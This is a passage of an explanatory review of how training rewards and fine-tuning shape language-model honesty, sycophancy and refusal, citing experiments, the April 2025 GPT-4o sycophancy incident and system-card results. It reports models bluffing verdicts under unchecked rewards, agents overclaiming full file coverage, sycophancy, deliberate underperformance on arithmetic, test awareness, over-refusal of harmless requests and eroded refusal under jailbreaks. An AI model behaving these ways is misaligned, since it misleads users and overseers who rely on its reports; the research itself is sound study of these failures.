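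The result is consistent with the predicted ceiling, but one run per model at each ratio is too few to locate it precisely. On code, the predicted ceiling is barely above the 2.1 needed to avoid a dip, so almost no ratio avoids both problems. On two-level puzzles, the predicted ceiling is about 4, above every ratio tested.

### Paying generously, then cutting

A developer can avoid much of the early loss by changing the reward during training. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a checked reward at a payoff ratio above 1, then cutting the reward once the model's success rate has risen. The cut should be safe if the payoff ratio, recalculated with the new success rate, is still above 1.

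On two-level puzzles, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95. The success rate had risen to 0.866 by then, so the recalculated ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89 and 99 per cent for another 100 steps. In four runs that used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 6 and 48 per cent before recovering.

On three-level puzzles, sharpening served as the generous phase. After the cut, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in three runs and finished at 78 to 82 per cent. Runs without that phase finished at 20 to 47 per cent.

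Checking answers during the generous phase also mattered. After 100 steps of generous random rewards on two-level puzzles, the success rate was still 0.76. When training then continued with checked answers and lower rewards, honesty fell to 29 per cent before recovering to 83 per cent. This run recovered even though its recalculated ratio was 0.93, so the rule for when to cut rewards may be stricter than necessary. The researchers did not test the schedule on code, where the low ceiling would limit how generous the first phase could be.

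### Is honesty lost or overridden?

A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones, or it might still represent the difference but report the wrong verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test which had happened. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning and applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

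The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, close to perfect separation. But its scores had shifted towards "derivable", so with the original cutoff it labelled 55 to 98 per cent of underivable puzzles as derivable. A monitor using that cutoff would therefore have missed many of the false answers.

These models still had the information needed for an honest answer, so in that sense their honesty was overridden rather than lost. It is still not easy to restore, because once a model stops making attempts, the same reward no longer reinforces them. The probe detects whether a puzzle is derivable, but it cannot show why a model gives the wrong verdict or whether it intends to deceive. The probe's AUROC in collapsed models was slightly lower on three-level puzzles, at 0.90 to 0.95, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not run it on the code models.

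### Evidence from larger models

The theory describes only the direction of a small training step and replaces individual interactions between items with averages. The tests used small models, artificial rewards and runs of at most 200 steps. Experiments with larger models have found related failures, but they did not measure κ or vary the payoff ratio around the threshold.

The closest parallel to the ceiling is in debugging. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to repair buggy programs, with a reward that depended only on passing tests. They then asked the models to fix programs that had no bugs. The table shows the percentage of these programs that each model left untouched.

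| Model size | Before training | Reward for passing tests | Added reward for precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6 | 19.3 | 48.0 |
| 9 billion | 36.6 | 30.7 | 51.6 |
| 27 billion | 31.1 | 26.9 | 45.8 |

As in the run on buggy functions alone, training only on faulty code made models more likely to treat correct code as faulty. The effect was smaller in the larger models. Although the models made more needless edits, all three broke fewer of the correct programs than before training. Rewarding edits only when they helped fix a bug reversed the effect, even though the training data still contained no correct programs.

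Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model on almost the same task as in the code experiments. The model had to judge whether a program was correct and, if not, supply a counterexample. In a diagnostic run, they rewarded only agreement with the true verdict. About 85 per cent of the training programs were faulty, so a model could score well by always guessing "faulty". The reward rose, but accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent, and the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. This shortcut was the opposite of the bluff in *Honesty Is a Race*, because the reward used the true verdict and gave no credit for calling a faulty program correct.

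Deng and colleagues then tied most of the reward for rejecting a program to evidence that it was faulty. A correct "faulty" verdict earned only 0.05, and a counterexample that broke the program earned another 0.75. Training with this reward raised the share of faulty programs that the model could break from 40.6 to 62.7 per cent, and verdict accuracy from 71.4 to 87.4 per cent. An extra penalty for accepting faulty programs had a drawback similar to exceeding the ceiling. On hard problems, it cut the share of correct programs that the model accepted from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent.

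Frontier models also make claims about their work that their own records contradict. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, the model either claimed full coverage in its final report or did not disclose the gap. Rewarding claims of completion without checking them could produce this behaviour, but Smyth and colleagues tested only finished models and could not determine its cause.

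## Sycophancy under training for approval and warmth

Rewarding a model for approval has much the same weakness as rewarding it for a verdict that no one checks. A person rating an answer may not know whether it is right but can easily tell whether it is agreeable. If raters sometimes prefer agreement to correction, a model can get more reward by agreeing with people who are wrong.

### How approval becomes a reward

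The preference judgments used in RLHF often come from hired raters. They can also come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by a chat service's users, or from another language model that judges answers against a written rubric.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that when a user is wrong, raters prefer an answer that agrees over an equally well-written correction 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model would then score agreement higher by the log odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If training maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the model's original odds of agreeing by *e*^(0.20/β). A model that initially agreed with 20 per cent of false claims would then agree with 23 per cent if β = 1 and 65 per cent if β = 0.1.

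The same raters can therefore produce a mildly or a severely sycophantic model, depending on the training settings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence of RLHF amplifying sycophancy is observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

### Do people prefer agreement?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants sometimes abandoned it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user, even a hesitant one, reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

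To find out whether human feedback rewarded this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the raters chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

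The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar bias. Sharma and colleagues had it score answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored below it 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

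Training against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and more often repeated users' mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. When the researchers instead took answers from an earlier model and kept those that the reward model scored highest, some forms of sycophancy declined. Human feedback was therefore probably one source of sycophancy, but not the only one.

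Agreement is also often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that did not. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
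|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, which weakens the theory that raters simply like flattery. A model trained on such data could still overgeneralize and agree with invalid claims too, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the data.

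The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. These voters strongly preferred agreement when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that suggests why. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make up with the other person. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. Training on user satisfaction could therefore reward answers that leave users worse informed about their own conduct.

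### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

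The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's rewards were already based on many considerations, such as whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but which can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift caused by weakening its primary reward signal.

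The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

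OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but no test required for deployment measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions outweighed the good results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update had begun to reward. If users like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model should do well on such tests. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was safe.

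OpenAI's account of its own decisions is reliable. The company added the reward, had no deployment test for sycophancy, and launched the model despite the testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is much less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It published no reward weights, no sycophancy scores from before and after the update, and no results from training without one of the changes, so we can't tell from the incident how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

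### Training models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the University of Oxford ran a controlled experiment to isolate one change, a warmer style. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one more warmly while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They checked a random sample of 50.

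They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o. They compared each original model with its fine-tuned version after two passes through the data, by which point most of the gain in warmth had occurred.

The models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before the training, error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tasks. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points.)

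Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals', in percentage points.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

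Expressions of anger or happiness did not significantly change the effect of warmth training, so sadness mattered more than emotion in general. When users stated false beliefs, the original models also made more errors, but the warm models' error rate rose further, to 11 percentage points above the originals'. Only about 4 of those points depend on the user having stated a belief. The other 7 or so match the general loss of accuracy, which appeared even when the user offered no opinion for the model to agree with.

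### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of them. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

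The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the models had not become less capable in general, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. All five models still refused harmful requests at a similar rate, so the training eroded truthfulness but not refusal.

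Instructing three of the original models to be warm, without any training, produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for the Qwen model and up to 12 for the larger Llama model. So the models may have already associated a warm style with accommodating the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this association could come from human conversation, where people often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship.

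It is less clear which part of "warmth" caused the harm. The rewritten replies contained validating language as well as empathy and informal wording. Training a model to validate users may make it more sycophantic even if a friendly tone alone would not. The cold replies were also more direct than the warm ones, so the two sets differed in more than warmth. No reward or training example in the fine-tuning was meant to protect accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, but they did not test either.

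Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect if an AI judge rewards supportive behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasized either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained towards the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9 per cent of tests on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite rubrics and 37.9 per cent for a neutral one. The gap between the opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000.

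That effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. The wording of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. A Claude model wrote each rubric from the value's name, and its rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A rubric could instead define harmony as correcting people tactfully.

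### Sycophancy in current models

Developers have known about sycophancy for years, but newer models are not consistently better. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), reports on a Stanford study that retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

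Some models have improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports markedly less sycophancy than in its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The main evidence is an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model, in which one AI model probed the tested model and another scored its behaviour. Anthropic also used MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure.

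| Model | Contradicted its own belief |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% |

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5 but did worse on this test, so greater capability does not by itself make a model less likely to yield to pressure. Sonnet 5's honesty did not improve in every respect, since it was somewhat more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to follow a system prompt that told it to deceive users, although this remained rare.

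Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for answers that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Anthropic considers this increase "potentially linked" to the drop in sycophancy. People who tried the model before its release found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations than Sonnet 4.6, and the audit found no improvement in warmth. A cooler tone alongside less sycophancy fits the Oxford result, but the two Claude models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that reducing sycophancy caused the change in tone.

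The audit also depends on Anthropic's own scenarios and a Claude model as the judge. In about 6 per cent of transcripts, Sonnet 5 wrote that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects of this kind.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from several developers messages from invented users and counted how often each model agreed when it should have corrected or challenged the user. The rates ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. Researchers can trace such differences to a training stage only in open families such as OLMo and Tülu.

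Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message made all 14 models more sycophantic, raising the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The user's own profile added 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated it from the message. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. They do show that a sycophancy test run without user profiles can miss much of the problem in an assistant that stores information about its users.

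## Refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones

In the Oxford experiment, warmth training made models less truthful but left their refusals intact. Other kinds of harmless training can weaken refusal, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the training data and the test.

### A boundary that can move both ways

Training can make a model more likely to comply, so it answers more harmful requests, or more likely to refuse, so it declines more harmless ones. It can also make the model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, which makes both errors more common. The invented figures below are for a test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

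| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Boundary moves towards compliance | 75 | 3 | 39% |
| Boundary moves towards refusal | 97 | 25 | 61% |
| Boundary blurs | 80 | 20 | 50% |

In the last row, both kinds of error have doubled, but the overall refusal rate is unchanged. A developer who tested only harmful requests would notice that change, but would mistake the third row for an improvement with no downside.

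The figures come from a simple statistical model in which every request has a harmfulness score, the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve, and the language model refuses any request that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the language model refuse fewer harmless requests but answer more harmful ones. To reduce both errors, training has to move the two curves further apart by making the language model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

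### The 2023 findings

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
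|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

A single pass through the data was enough to cause these changes. Larger updates and smaller batches generally made them worse. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so an average over all categories understates the damage in these four.

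Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, its harmfulness rate was 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 per cent respectively, compared with 5.5 per cent originally.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, had more success with safety examples, but they started from models that had never learned to refuse. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, 44 of the 50 LLaMA answers they checked by hand were unsafe. A few hundred examples, about 3 per cent of the data, made the answers substantially safer. The result shows that a little safety data can create refusal in a model that lacks it, but not that the same amount would restore refusal damaged by later training.

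With 2,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The overcaution did not show up in general tests such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model scored 77.2 per cent with no safety examples and 77.1 per cent with 2,000. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions were more likely to comply with harmful requests phrased as instructions.

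### Six training objectives compared

The training objective may also affect how much refusal erodes. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six objectives and budgets of 25,000 to 800,000 training tokens. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then reworded harmful requests in five ways meant to get around refusal and measured how often these jailbreaks succeeded.

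At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the training objectives differed in task performance but hardly at all in jailbreak success rate. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the jailbreak rates diverged from about 200,000 tokens, rising most steeply for SFT and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the ORPO objective had a jailbreak success rate of 8.7 per cent and a mathematics accuracy of 60.0 per cent. Inoculation prompting, another objective, gave a similar jailbreak success rate of 9.3 per cent and a much higher mathematics accuracy of 73.5 per cent.

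The table gives the same model's average jailbreak success over all the mathematics budgets, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Objective | How it trains the model | Jailbreak success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates example answers | 8.5 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | Favours a better answer over a worse one | 9.1 ± 1.3 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitates answers that follow a "safe" or "unsafe" tag | 9.5 ± 1.4 |
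| Inoculation prompting | Imitates answers, with about half the prompts openly asking for bad behaviour | 10.1 ± 1.4 |
| ORPO | Imitates the better answer and also favours it over the worse one | 6.8 ± 1.0 |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Imitates answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 11.5 ± 1.6 |

These averages fit poorly with the reported divergence. SFT has the second-lowest average, and the KL penalty, which was meant to limit the damage, has the highest. On the other three subjects, all six averages lie between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, and their intervals overlap. ORPO's advantage in mathematics is the clearest difference, but even there its interval slightly overlaps SFT's.

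A plausible reason for ORPO's advantage over DPO is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of two answers. Suppose training lowers the better answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 and the worse answer's from 0.05 to 0.01. The ratio rises from 2 to 5, so the DPO loss improves, even though the model now gives both answers less often and something else more often. ORPO's imitation term penalizes the fall in the better answer's probability.

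The training data also differed slightly, because the worse answers used for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones that were not used for SFT. The unsafe answers may have helped ORPO, but they cannot explain why DPO did no better than SFT.

Other properties changed differently from refusal. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements, while ORPO and the KL penalty prevented any significant change. Inoculation prompting seemed to protect refusal but not the model's broader character. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some models may have scored as safer only because they declined more requests of every kind.

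### Do refusal and false statements share attention heads?

It is not obvious why training on mathematics or general instructions should affect refusal. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some attention heads contribute both to refusals and to false statements. If so, training that suppresses the false statements would weaken refusal as a side effect.

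To test this, they trained a small add-on that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then applied it in reverse, at increasing strengths, to push the model towards truthful answers. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests. All results are percentages.

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
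|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Truthfulness and harmful answers rose together, mainly at high strengths. An equally strong push in an unrelated direction might also disrupt refusal, so the table alone does not show that truthfulness and refusal share components.

Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how far the log probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell. A head's score was the wrong answer's fall minus the right answer's, so falls of 0.5 and 0.1 gave a score of 0.4, meaning the head had been supporting the wrong answer. They used the same method to find the heads that support refusal, comparing refusals with harmful answers, and found that some heads supported both refusals and wrong answers.

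They then suppressed the top 20 heads in the overlap and strengthened others that do not support refusal. Harmful answers became much more common. This confirms that refusal depends on the suppressed heads, but that would be true even if those heads' connection with false statements were incidental.

The most relevant test used harmless training data, a set of commonsense questions. In one version, the researchers protected refusal by removing the part of each update that would change the features that carry it, much as gradient surgery removes the part that opposes a safety gradient. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into individual features. The TruthfulQA scores here are for multiple-choice questions and are not comparable with those above.

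| Training | Commonsense accuracy (%) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 0.8 | 34.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.2 | 9.2 | 34.6 |
| SFT with LoRA | 80.8 | 2.9 | 33.2 |
| SFT with refusal features protected | 82.7 | 0.6 | 36.5 |

These results only partly support the explanation. Protecting the features prevented the loss of refusal, although the improvement over LoRA was only about a dozen of 500 prompts. But ordinary SFT weakened refusal without making the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, so a gain in truthfulness can't have caused the loss of refusal in that run. The protected model also scored best on all three measures, so a developer does not have to give up one behaviour to improve the other, even if the two share heads.

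### Displaced refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, locate the damage in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. Earlier research had found a few directions in the space of activations that control refusal, and Asif and Amiri treat these directions as the edges of a cone. A harmful prompt normally produces an activation with a large component in the space they span, and the model refuses.

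An invented example with two-number activations and one refusal direction, (1, 0), shows how Asif and Amiri measure the change caused by fine-tuning. Suppose a harmful prompt first produces the activation (3, 4). Its length is 5 and its component along the refusal direction is 3, so its alignment with refusal is 3/5, or 0.6. If fine-tuning moves the activation to (1.4, 4.8), the length is still 5 but the alignment falls to 0.28. The change is (−1.6, 0.8), and its component along the refusal direction is 89 per cent of its length, a figure Asif and Amiri call interference. They also recompute the refusal directions after training to see whether they have turned.

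During fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten harmful examples, alignment fell, the directions turned, and interference rose as harmful answers became more common. Because the examples were deliberately harmful, these measurements are only indirect evidence about ordinary training.

Their remedy, RefusalGuard, leaves the model's parameters alone and trains small edits to its activations. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of the part of each edit that lies in the refusal space:

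loss = task loss + λ × |refusal part of the edit|²

After training on the ten harmful examples with LoRA, the Llama model gave harmful answers to between 69 and 75 per cent of prompts on three tests. With RefusalGuard, it gave harmful answers to between 0.9 and 2.0 per cent. But its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was lower with RefusalGuard (67 per cent) than with LoRA (76 per cent).

### How this differs from forgetting

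Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of refusal: a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites something a network learned earlier.

Forgetting alone does not explain why refusal would suffer more than other abilities. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that learning the new task suppresses components that refusal also needs. Asif and Amiri argue that training moves activations along the directions that carry refusal, and they conclude that general forgetting does not adequately explain the loss. The two accounts are compatible, because components such as attention heads help produce the activations in which those directions lie.

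A model that was forgetting how to refuse would probably also show displaced directions, so the displacement does not rule out forgetting. The effect of the penalty is better evidence. Edits to the activations without the penalty damaged refusal quickly, and adding the penalty largely prevented this, so refusal seems to depend on a small part of the activation space that training can leave alone. A sharper test would protect an equal number of random directions and check whether refusal survived just as well.

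### Models trained only to be helpful

Some developers remove refusal on purpose to make a *helpful-only* model, which complies with every request. Researchers can then test, for example, whether the model has dangerous knowledge of biology or computer security. This training can also change properties the developers meant to keep.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (June 2026) examined five helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified Qwen models, one named Jinx. Jinx often suggested dangerous or criminal acts in reply to harmless questions. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, mostly in responses that expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

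Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, as did Opus 4.5 to a lesser extent. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often complied and then expressed regret when the user asked about it, so their behaviour was inconsistent even within a conversation.

Most of the models trained not to refuse also validated users' delusions. Such training may therefore teach a model not to disagree, which would connect the loss of refusal with sycophancy. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts. They had apparently lost the ability to refuse on instruction, rather than learned to do whatever the developer asked.

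The researchers reproduced many of these problems by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, using SFT and reinforcement learning. As a control, they ran the SFT stage on the same amount of harmless data. Those models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. This suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the problems, although Qi and colleagues found a stronger effect from harmless data in 2023.

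Fine-tuning on harmless data may be riskier if earlier training has already changed the model. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's internal helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and fine-tuning on harmless human data made this worse.

Two additions to the training reduced the side effects in the June 2026 study. The researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave and trained the models on questions about it. In some runs, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The resulting models were less misaligned, expressed regret less often and were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, while still complying with harmful requests by default.

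After this remedy, the models still often validated delusions, and those trained on the synthetic documents were more likely to deliberately do badly on arithmetic when a good score would work against a goal they had been given. Helpful-only training also made the models less likely to offer sympathy to a user who mentioned a bereavement or a breakup.

Training can also make good behaviour harder to remove. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made models more truthful, more open to correction, and harder to steer towards harm through later fine-tuning.

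### How much depends on the test

Many studies of fine-tuning and safety try only a few settings, often without checking whether the model has learned its new task well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that this makes the studies' conclusions unreliable. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and tested the resulting 400 checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts.

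For the four datasets with checkable answers, the table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, classified as harmful. Each figure after training comes from the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, which a developer would be most likely to use.

| Model | Before training | Grade-school mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no questions |
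|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and several are improvements. The two largest increases, in the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are probably misleading. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and did so even in response to harmful requests. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the answers' coherence alongside any safety score.

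Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then less common again. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the rate was close to its original level after the last pass. A study that stopped after one pass, as Qi and colleagues' main experiment did, could therefore find more damage than one that trained until the model had mastered the task. The cause of the recovery is unknown, but the recovery is evidence against simple forgetting as the explanation for the increase, because the data contained nothing that would teach the model to refuse again.

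The choice of test could reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, the larger Llama model gave fewer harmful answers than before on one set of prompts and more on another. Harmfulness and compliance also did not always rise and fall together, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with safe information instead of refusing. In the smallest model, harmful answers became less common during training on Alpaca while compliance rose.

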